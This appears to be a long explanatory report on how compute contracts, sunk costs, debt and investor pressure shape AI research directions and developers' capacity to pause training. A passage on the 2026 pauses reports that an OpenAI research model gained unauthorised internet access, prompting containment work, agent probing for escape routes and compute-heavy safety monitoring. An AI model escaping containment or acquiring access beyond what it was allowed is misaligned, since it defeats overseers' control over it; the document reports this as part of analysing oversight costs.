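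This is much better evidence about companies than the questionnaires are, but the effect is modest. If buyers would otherwise have sold 100 of these businesses in a given period, the higher cost would have reduced that to 91 or 92. The cost increases were also modest, and nobody knows how the effect would grow with commitments as large as those in AI. Guenzel found a larger effect when the leader who had approved the spending still ran the company, as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg all do. However, selling an acquired business is a public admission of failure, while a developer can drop a research method without telling anyone.

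Executives might also persist because they expect others to judge them for giving up. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that participants rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they stuck with an earlier investment. An executive who knew a project was wasteful could still gain personally by continuing it. But Guenzel found little sign of this motive in acquisitions. Younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect, didn't show a stronger sunk-cost effect than older ones.

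One remedy is to give the later decision to somebody who didn't make the first one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*). But a new decision maker may not be enough, because people also take account of costs somebody else has paid, as Olivola (2018) found in eight experiments with 6,076 participants. That could help explain why only part of Guenzel's effect disappeared when the chief executive left.

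### How a contract changes the cheapest method

A take-or-pay contract can influence research even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose a developer can get the same result by two methods. Method H uses 80 units of compute and costs 10 in staff time, perhaps because it tests thousands of variants automatically. Method L uses 10 units of compute and costs 50 in staff time, because researchers must first work out which variants are worth testing. If each unit of compute costs 1, H costs 90 in total and L costs 60, so the developer should choose L.

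Now suppose the developer has already promised to pay for 80 units and has no other use for them. It pays the same for compute whichever method it chooses, so only the staff costs differ. H adds 10 in staff costs and L adds 50, so under the textbook rule the developer should choose H.

The result changes if the developer can earn something from spare compute, by renting it out or serving customers with it. Let v be what each spare unit can earn. Using a unit for research then costs the developer v, even though it has already paid for the unit. H costs 10 + 80v and L costs 50 + 10v, so H is cheaper when

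10 + 80v < 50 + 10v

v < 40/70, or about 0.57

| What a spare unit earns, v | Cost of H | Cost of L | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | H |
| 0.30 | 34 | 53 | H |
| 0.57 | 56 | 56 | Neither |
| 1.00 | 90 | 60 | L |
| 1.25 | 110 | 62.5 | L |

In general, the threshold is the staff cost that H saves divided by the extra compute it uses. If H saved only 10 in staff costs and still used 70 extra units of compute, the developer would choose H only if v fell below about 0.14. A mild glut therefore changes the choice only between methods that were already close in cost, while a severe one can favour methods that waste a lot of compute.

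There was no glut in 2026. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute". Any compute its researchers use therefore reduces the amount it can sell. By the rough calculation from its quarterly accounts, each extra dollar of compute brought in about $1.25 of revenue in the third quarter. If v is 1.25, L is cheaper by 47.5, compared with 30 at the contract price. A shortage gives a developer more reason to look for methods that save compute, however much it has committed to buy.

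That could change quickly. A developer that signed a contract for Nvidia's H100 chips at the August 2026 rate of about $2.80 an hour would reach the 0.57 threshold if the market rate fell to $1.60. The market rate was about $1.70 in October 2025. The developer might reach the threshold sooner if its contract barred it from subletting the chips, or if it had to offer a discount to find a tenant.

If a developer's minimum spend covers ten years as a whole, spare capacity has some value even when nobody wants to rent it, because the developer can spend the money later. A separate minimum for each year would give the developer a much stronger reason to use everything it had paid for.

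Internal budgets could have the same effect as a glut. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool shared by research and customers, but doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. If a company gives each research team a fixed allowance of chips that it can't exchange for more staff, the team will treat its compute as free and choose H, even while the company is turning customers away. The company could correct this by charging teams what the compute could earn elsewhere, or by letting them trade chips for salaries.

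Whatever the cause, a temporary preference for H could outlast the contract. Researchers who used H for five years would improve it and build tools for it, so H might still be the cheaper option when the developer next had to pay for compute. A sensible response to a glut could then turn into the path dependence that Arthur described.

### Owners who refuse a good project

Debt creates a different problem, which economists call debt overhang. The people who pay for a new project may not be the ones who benefit from it. Myers (1976; journal version 1977) showed in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* that a firm acting in its shareholders' interest may therefore turn down a project worth more than it costs.

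Suppose a firm owes 100 and has assets worth only 60. It could take on a project that costs 30 and returns 50, but its owners would have to provide the 30. Without the project, the creditors get 60 and the owners get nothing. With it, the firm has 110, so the creditors get their full 100 and the owners get 10. The owners would pay 30 to receive 10, so they refuse, even though the project would create 20 of value.

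The owners would want to fund the project only if it returned more than 70, which is its cost plus the 40 that the firm can't currently repay. For a developer, the project could be a change to a better research method. Myers argued that firms can support less debt when their value depends on future investments that they may choose not to make, including research and development. Much of a developer's value depends on models it hasn't trained yet, so heavy debt could harm it more than it would harm the owner of a finished office building.

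The owners' refusal to invest is a problem only when the debt falls due after the firm has to decide on the project. If the debt falls due before then, the creditors can take over and carry out the project themselves.

Myers doubted that a loan contract could solve this by requiring the firm to accept every good project. Shareholders have limited liability, so the firm can't force them to put in more money. A court would also struggle to work out what a rejected project had been worth, and managers who didn't want to invest could give a pessimistic estimate.

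If the creditors instead reduced the debt from 100 to 75, they would receive 75 rather than 60, and the owners would get 35 for the 30 they invest. Reducing the debt to any figure between 60 and 80 would leave both sides better off. One bank could agree to this, but a firm with dozens of creditors may fail to reach a deal because each creditor hopes the others will make the concession.

### Gambling with creditors' money

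Debt can also make owners too willing to take risks. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analyses the costs that arise when owners control a firm that has borrowed money. One comes from risk-shifting, in which owners choose a riskier project because they keep the gains if it succeeds, while creditors bear much of the loss if it fails.

Suppose the same firm can put its 60 of assets into a venture that has a one-in-five chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns nothing. The venture returns 40 on average, so its expected loss is 20. But if it succeeds, the owners keep 100 after repaying the debt. The venture is therefore worth 20 to them on average, whereas they would get nothing if the firm avoided the risk.

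| | No new project | Sound project | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, after any new money put in | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Creditors receive | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Owners' gain or loss | 0 | −20 | +20 |

The owners would choose the gamble and refuse the sound project, the worst combination for everyone together. Lenders can foresee this when they make the loan, so they charge higher interest or limit what the firm may do with its assets. The owners therefore bear part of the cost in advance. Executives who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may also prefer less risk than shareholders do.

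Debt doesn't always discourage a change of direction. A developer in financial trouble might refuse to pay for a modest improvement in method, yet spend its remaining money on one enormous training run or an untested paradigm. It might also release a model too early, since the owners of a nearly bankrupt firm have little to lose if the release goes badly. For a developer that wanted to slow down for safety reasons, this pressure to gamble could matter more than the reluctance to invest.

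Both problems largely disappear if the firm can comfortably repay what it owes. If the firm had assets of 200 instead of 60, its owners would receive the whole gain of 20 from the sound project. They would also bear the whole average loss of 20 from the gamble, because the creditors would get their money even if it failed. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, so neither problem should affect it much now. A small cloud provider that has borrowed against a single customer's contract is more exposed, and a developer could become so too if investors' expectations collapsed.

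### When a compute contract acts like debt

A bond and a take-or-pay contract both require fixed payments, but a bond's issuer has already received the money it is repaying, while a customer with a take-or-pay contract will receive compute for each payment. A contract to pay 100 for compute worth 100 therefore adds nothing to the customer's net debts.

If the market price fell and the same compute were worth only 60, the contract would leave the developer 40 worse off. A developer with no other assets would then be in the same position as the firm that owed 100 and had 60, and its owners would have the same reasons to refuse sound projects and accept bad gambles. If the price rose to 150, the contract would be worth 50, as long as the developer could use the compute or rent it out.

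Compute contracts are most like debt during a compute glut, which is also when they encourage researchers to use methods that waste compute. These two effects can conflict. Spare capacity makes a compute-heavy experiment very cheap, but the owners may not want to pay the researchers who would run it. The experiment is most likely to go ahead if the developer still has cash of its own.

How closely a contract resembles debt also depends on its terms. Anthropic's non-cancellable leases on Google-designed chips are among the contracts that resemble it most. If Anthropic pays part of that rent with notes, as its agreement with Broadcom allows, the rent becomes debt in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX will resemble debt only for the length of the notice period. A contract that depends on the supplier finding a site creates hardly any debt until the supplier delivers.

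Bankruptcy also treats leases and service contracts differently from loans. An American company in bankruptcy can usually reject a continuing lease or service contract. The supplier then has a claim for its losses, which may be smaller than the remaining payments if it can rent the equipment to another customer. A lender can generally claim the whole unpaid loan. Compute suppliers can therefore recover more when other customers still want the chips, which is least likely in a general slump.

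### Promises to investors

When a company tells investors it will build more or grow faster, it is usually making a forecast rather than taking on a debt. Shareholders can sue if the company misled them about its plans, but securities law doesn't require it to carry out a plan it has openly changed.

Anthropic's prospectus says the company must expand its revenue rapidly, but this is only a warning, and the company's legal duty is to pay its suppliers. Kahn notes that the prospectus also warns that Anthropic may have to lower its prices, which would make those payments harder to meet without changing what it owes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider its public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit if their only complaint was that the directors had accepted lower profits for the sake of safety.

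Investors can still put pressure on a company by selling its shares or declining to buy new ones. This matters most to a developer that needs their money to pay its suppliers. If a pause halved Anthropic's share price, the company would have to issue twice as many new shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet could more easily ignore such a fall because it has advertising income.

A forecast has legal consequences once a lender writes it into a contract. For example, if Anthropic had issued $10 billion of notes to Broadcom, missing the notes' revenue conditions would cost it an extra $400 million a year in interest, though it could still slow down without breaking the agreement.

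## Where research money and researchers go

A developer that has to pay for surplus compute can find that compute-heavy research is the cheapest kind to do. Investment could also narrow research across the field if companies with large clusters hire most of the researchers, or if researchers elsewhere choose topics that suit those companies. Joshi thinks language models may draw money and talent away from other approaches, including neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. He gave no data, but other researchers have collected data on the topics of AI papers, where AI scientists work and who builds the largest models.

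### The diversity of AI papers

The most careful attempt to measure narrowing comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?* They collected 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted on the arXiv website by August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used a program to sort them into more than 550 topics according to which words appeared together. They then measured diversity in three ways:

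- Balance is how evenly the papers are spread across topics.
- The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has.
- The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

Suppose a field has three topics, with 50%, 30% and 20% of its papers, and the distance between any two topics is 1. The Rao-Stirling score is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.31. If the first topic grows to 80% and the others shrink to 10% each, the score falls to 0.17. The Weitzman score doesn't change, because all three topics still exist.

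The diversity of AI research, as measured by balance and Rao-Stirling, rose sharply after 2012, while deep learning (neural networks with many layers) was spreading, and stopped rising around 2017. Klinger and colleagues got similar results with a different definition of AI, a different sorting program, and a sample of 1,000 papers from each year. In some of these versions, diversity fell slightly at the end of the period.

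These measures use shares, so they can miss growth in absolute numbers. If a topic went from 2% of 10,000 papers to 1% of 40,000, its share would halve even though the number of papers doubled from 200 to 400. The field was growing about that fast, and 60% of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018.

Research diversity levelled off years before the present construction boom, and the study's data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The study therefore can't show that today's data centres have narrowed research, but it suggests that research can stop diversifying without spending on this scale.

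Klinger and colleagues also found that, in equal samples of papers from after 2015, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure than those without. Companies published more on computer vision, language, advertising and the efficient use of GPUs, and less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. The difference was less clear when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. On the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, companies were narrower in all 12 versions of the calculation, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only three. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

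Companies took part in a minority of the papers, so they could narrow the field much more by influencing other researchers than through their own papers. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations, even after adjustment for topic and year, and 60% of them also had a university author. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and doesn't establish cause. Universities may have copied companies, or both may have moved towards methods that were working.

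### Who has the people and the machines

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of AI research resources had grown on almost every measure they used.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
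| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, led on benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021, industry's image recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Ahmed and his co-authors used parameter counts as a stand-in for compute, though they are only a rough guide to it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of deep learning. By 2023, all ten of the largest models came from industry, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of how company and university research have converged.

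This is good evidence that universities can't build frontier models on their own, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have studied something different. A graduate who joins Google to train large networks may have wanted to do that all along and chosen Google because it had the chips. Klinger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by tracking whether individual researchers change topics after they move from a university to a company. That test would still have to account for people who move because their interests have already changed.

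### Since the arrival of ChatGPT

More recent studies find a much larger shift in attention. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows five AI publication venues from 2017 to 2025 and reports that the ranking of topics changed abruptly at all five after 2022. At the venue for language research, the number of papers on large language models rose to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, formerly the leading topic, had peaked around 2019. Smaller topics such as grammar correction kept roughly the same number of papers and so lost share.

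*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and finds 45 rising, 71 roughly stable and 34 declining. It suggests that deep learning may have overshadowed some of the other topics. In software engineering, *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) finds that papers on language models account for nearly all the recent growth in publications but have not displaced non-AI research wholesale. More than 90% of them address problems the field had already been studying with earlier neural networks.

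A count of topics can also overstate or understate how many methods researchers are trying. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes AI research as moving from model scale and basic perception towards safety, agents and systems that combine text with images, but a researcher can work on all of these topics with the same language model. Conversely, the single topic "large language models" could include transformers, state space models and diffusion models.

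The wording of papers can distort measures of research diversity. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared papers by their key phrases and found an apparent fall in diversity in the health and life sciences after 2022. Removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of the fall, because the papers had become more alike in format rather than subject.

The shift in AI papers is too large to be an effect of wording. But it followed the release of a product that worked surprisingly well, which attracted investors and researchers at about the same time. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* rightly says that its findings fit the idea that researchers choose problems because a new tool makes them easier, but don't establish it. To separate the effect of money from the effect of results, someone would have to find researchers who gained or lost access to compute for reasons unrelated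 to their ideas, and compare what they worked on afterwards.

### What AI researchers told AAAI

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). This seems to conflict with the idea that researchers go only where they expect the greatest progress. TechSpot attributes the result to 475 AI researchers and describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, but the survey's phrase was broader and covered more than language models.

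The 76% probably represents far fewer than 475 people. In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) says that 475 people took part in the survey and chose which themes to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If the share for AGI was between the two, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Two-thirds of all participants worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Academics have less access to large clusters, which could make them more alert to the limits of scaling or more inclined to hope that it has limits.

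Another part of the survey asked more directly about cause. According to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the same report's chapter on exaggerated claims, 74% of those who answered its questions agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. Only about 170 people, or 36% of participants, chose that theme, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected. They were probably more worried about hype than their colleagues. Hype also isn't the same as investment, although each tends to feed the other.

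AAAI published the report in March 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old. The leading models have since improved a great deal, as their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because they expected progress to level off soon was wrong. But developers changed their training methods while they added compute, and the question left unclear whether a new training method counts as a current approach. Respondents who thought scaling would need help from new ideas could fairly count the new training methods as that help.

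The answers also don't show that researchers are working against their own judgement. Someone can doubt that language models will lead to AGI and still study them because they are useful, or because millions of people rely on them.

### Who benefits from scale

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, thinks the industry has locked into large-scale models because they suit its dominant companies. She argues that there are many ways to build AI, some of which use much less power. But for a decade, companies that run cloud businesses have dominated the laboratories, and they can afford large-scale models more easily than smaller competitors can.

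One explanation for the shift toward scale is that it produced better results. AlexNet came from a university group, before cloud companies had much reason to care about neural networks. Until 2017, academics led 77% of the time on a standard test of whether a program can tell positive text from negative text. Since 2020, industry has always led on that test, alone or with universities, as one would expect if larger models were simply better.

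OpenAI's history also fits this reply, because it decided to scale before most of the money from cloud companies arrived. It began in 2015 as a non-profit without a cloud business, and in 2019 it created a capped-profit company to raise more money for compute and staff. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, also chose to train large language models.

West's argument works better as an explanation of why so few alternatives got comparable funding. Microsoft could pay OpenAI partly in cloud services and gain a large customer for its data centres. A start-up whose method ran on a few ordinary processors would have had nothing similar to offer Microsoft. Comparing results doesn't fully answer this point, because one approach had billions of dollars behind it and the others had research grants. Cloud companies' interests could have strengthened the lead of an approach that had earned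 its initial success, through the kind of increasing returns Arthur described.

### Companies founded on other ideas

Since 2024, investors have put large sums into start-ups whose founders say the main approach to AI is missing something. Three of the best-known founders left large AI developers to start their companies.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He thinks predicting text is a poor route to understanding the physical world. AMI is building "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next. The models predict a compressed description of the scene, because predicting every pixel would waste computation on details such as the movement of leaves.

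Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of AlexNet's creators, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. The company has revealed little about its methods and says it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling. He was particularly interested in why people need much less data to learn than models do.

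David Silver led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build systems that learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning, without relying on what humans have written.

| Company | Funding announced by April 2026 | Clues to its compute needs |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | A 2025 world model from LeCun's time at Meta had 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of video |
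| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion | Rents TPUs from Google |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Silver's earlier program AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games |

These are enormous sums for companies with no products, and they suggest that other ideas can get funding. They also show that the best-known researchers can leave. An unknown scientist with the same idea would find it much harder to raise a billion dollars.

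The start-ups' funding is small compared with spending on the main approach. It totals about $5.1 billion, which the five largest builders spend on property and equipment in about two days. This comparison overstates the gap in research funding, because most of the builders' money pays for capacity to serve customers for years, which a research company doesn't need.

The three companies also aren't as far from the main approach as their founders' criticisms suggest. AMI's world models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. Silver's method, reinforcement learning from experience, needs chips both to produce the experience and to learn from it, so it could need more compute than language models do. Both approaches would belong to the current paradigm under the definition Shah and colleagues use. Existing data centres would probably still be useful if either company succeeded.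 That may be partly why chip makers are willing to invest, and Nvidia has backed all three companies.

Investors have therefore shown they will fund a change of method. It is much harder to find anyone offering a billion dollars for a new paradigm that would make most of today's chips unnecessary. This could be because chip owners don't want such a change, or because nobody has proposed one that looks likely to work.

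### How much compute goes to research

Sutskever argued on the podcast that SSI's $3 billion goes further than it seems to. He said larger companies have to use much of their compute to serve customers, which leaves a much smaller gap in research compute.

Anthropic's prospectus lets us check this for one competitor. Tom's Hardware calculated the figures below from the filing, and some are estimates.

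| Use of Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Training, research and internal use accounted for about half of the total in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026. This category cost $5.93 billion in six months, nearly twice what SSI had raised by April 2025 and more than the announced funding of all three start-ups combined. Sutskever is right that comparing total compute exaggerates the gap, but the gap in research compute is still very large.

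Reports of how Anthropic splits its compute can differ without contradicting each other, because they may count different things. At most 27% goes to customers, or 34% if free users count as customers. Research spending in the company's accounts includes salaries, so it doesn't measure research compute. Research alone may also account for less than two-thirds of compute, since internal use includes employees using Claude for ordinary work.

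OpenAI seems to have had a similar split. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models.

Developers therefore have plenty of capacity to test unusual ideas. If Anthropic gave 5% of its $5.93 billion to methods far from its main line, it would spend about $300 million on them every six months, more than most university departments could expect to receive. Outsiders can't see whether it does. A company racing to release its next model has good reason to spend nearly all its research compute on improving the current one, and failed internal experiments seldom lead to papers. Studies based on publications could greatly underestimate or overestimate the diversity of research inside these companies.

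### Public compute

Governments could support ideas that companies neglect, but they spend much less on AI. Ahmed and his co-authors estimated that industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, compared with $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside defence. The industry figure covers far more than research, so the gap in research money was smaller. Academics still faced shortages of computing power. In Canada, their demand for GPUs on the national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform had met only 20% of it in recent years.

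Several governments have since expanded public compute. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government and donated machines. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs. By comparison, Oracle delivered about 55 times as many GPUs to its customers in one recent quarter.

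Some public programmes fund smaller versions of what companies are doing. In 2024 the European Commission ran a competition whose four winners shared 8 million hours of supercomputer time, on condition that they train models with at least 30 billion parameters. Split equally, that would be 2 million hours each, less than the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. The European Union's planned "AI gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each, would do the same kind of work on a larger scale. Better models for European languages and less dependence on American companies are stronger reasons to fund this work than research diversity.

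Other projects use publicly funded computers for medicine, climate science or safety research. They broaden the uses of AI and may make up for some of the neglect of health and ethics that Klinger and colleagues found in company research. Most of them still rely on neural networks, because GPUs are best suited to running them.

Support given as computing time can favour compute-heavy methods. Researchers who win a grant of GPU-hours usually can't sell them or use them to pay a colleague, so, like developers with surplus compute, they have reason to choose methods that use a lot of it. Someone whose idea needs three years of thought and one desktop computer gains nothing from a larger public cluster. A grant that recipients could spend on either chips or staff would avoid this bias.

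A few programmes pay for alternatives to GPUs. The American pilot includes time on experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory, which lets researchers try methods that run poorly on GPUs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £42 million to look for hardware that could cut the cost of training large AI models a thousandfold, including chips that compute with analogue signals or light. This hardware would still be meant for training the large models that companies already want.

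## Slowing down, by choice or for lack of money

A developer can also keep its method and train more slowly, or stop training for a while. People who argue that it can't afford to do so usually point to its compute bill. Anthropic has promised to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, about $191 million a day, and it owes most of that whether or not it trains anything. By this argument, a month's pause would waste $5.7 billion.

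### What a pause would cost

The daily figure overstates the cost of pausing. It is averaged over a year in which Anthropic expects to add a lot of capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute cost roughly $107 million a day, judging by its revenue and its revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic also owes the money whether or not it pauses, so under the textbook rule on sunk costs, the bill isn't a cost of pausing. Pausing would lose Anthropic whatever the compute would have produced, minus the value of what it can do with the compute instead.

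The main thing it can do is serve customers. Training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Applying that share to the $191 million gives these amounts of idle compute:

| What stops | Use of the freed compute | Idle compute per day |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including service to customers | None | $191 million |
| Training, research and internal use | None | $127 million |
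| Training, research and internal use | Half serves customers | $63 million |
| Training, research and internal use | All serves customers | $0 |

Anthropic had more demand than it could serve in 2026, so it could probably have sold a good deal of spare compute. If half of the freed compute had earned $1.25 per dollar, roughly the return on extra compute in the third quarter, it would have brought in about $79 million a day. The return would fall as Anthropic sold more, and further if several developers paused together and tried to sell their spare compute.

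Delaying the next model would probably cost more than leaving chips idle. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Suppose new models caused all of Anthropic's roughly 45% growth in the third quarter, and a two-week pause delayed every later release by two weeks. While growth continued at that rate, each quarter's revenue would be about 6% lower than without the pause, or roughly $1 billion lower on revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic would lose the same amount even if it rented all its compute by the hour.

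### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which gives the argument a partial test.

| Developer | What stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence that safeguards worked |
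| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | To strengthen containment |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | Safety |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Alignment and security |
| Anthropic, date not given | Pretraining of a new base model | More than a month | To protect the model from theft |

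OpenAI's first pause followed a security incident involving its own agents. On 20 July it shut down a service it used in training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company shifted resources towards safety.

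OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it didn't give a sum. Astra's training, which used more than 100,000 GPUs according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), suggests the scale. Renting 100,000 H100s for two weeks at the August price of about $2.80 an hour each would cost about $94 million. Newer chips cost more, but even $300 million would be less than two days of OpenAI's revenue at the rate Axios reported in September.

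Many of the chips were probably in use. In mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level, according to Fortune (2026).

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so a cluster that used to run 100 units of this work can now run about 83. Over a year, that loss is equivalent to stopping the work for about two months, although the overhead varies and applies only to monitored work.

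OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its large run on 28 August, once it had met the new security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. A company that cared most about its compute bill would have been less likely to keep its largest run on hold for weeks after other training had resumed, though it might also have restarted that run before some smaller ones.

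The September pause began after a research model gained unauthorised internet access. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September and says the research systems are separate from those customers use. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

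OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and it accepts that future models may find other gaps. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported separate weaknesses in its internal systems but had not verified its fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra involved a different kind of cost, because OpenAI had presumably paid for most of the training and was giving up sales. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish account based on reporting by Reuters and others, says OpenAI stopped the release for safety reasons. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which reduced the loss. By late October thezvi was looking ahead to a version 6.2, so OpenAI may replace the shelved model rather than release it.

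Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause in mid-August. But on 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two accounts may be compatible, since the pause covered only part of its training. It isn't clear whether all of this work has resumed.

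The delay to Anthropic's base model lasted longer and affected an earlier stage of training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the delay, citing the company's share prospectus. Anthropic was therefore willing to delay a major model on its own, at least for a month.

No public evidence shows that compute contracts shortened any of these pauses, and OpenAI attributes its restarts to completed security work. But the pauses were short, left most customers unaffected and stopped only part of the research, and a company under pressure to pay its bills might choose similar ones. They show that a developer with large commitments can stop some training for weeks, though they provide little evidence about whether it could stop for six months, the length the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

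### Rivals and contracts

When developers explain why they won't slow down alone, they mostly point to rivals. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the policy, version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic replaced it with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases.

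Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The timing gives his explanation some support, because Anthropic's minimum spending periods with Google and Amazon began in April and May, after it had dropped the commitment. But Anthropic may already have been planning those deals, and a company has good reason to blame its competitors rather than its own spending obligations.

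Dario Amodei called for a slower pace seven months later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that he promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its employees have. He also asked for American regulation and, until that is in place, voluntary cooperation between developers under a legal waiver. They would probably need the waiver because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Altman promised to match the offer on evaluator access.

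Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. According to Dagens PS, the company said the call to slow down was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic also increased its minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft that autumn. It can use the extra compute to serve customers, so this doesn't strictly contradict the essay, but a company preparing for a long pause would probably have wanted shorter contracts.

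Anthropic's prospectus makes its position on slowing down alone fairly clear. As thezvi reads it, the company will let the evaluators in on its own but wants the rest of Amodei's plan to apply to the whole industry. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warns that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer safety restrictions. thezvi thinks Anthropic is playing down how much it would give up for safety, which would be understandable in a document meant to sell shares.

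Anthropic has another argument against stopping, which would apply even if it had no rivals or contracts. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company says that making AI safer requires more powerful AI. If some safety problems appear only in more capable models, a pause would also delay research on them. But researchers can do a lot of safety work on existing models, as OpenAI did during its pauses.

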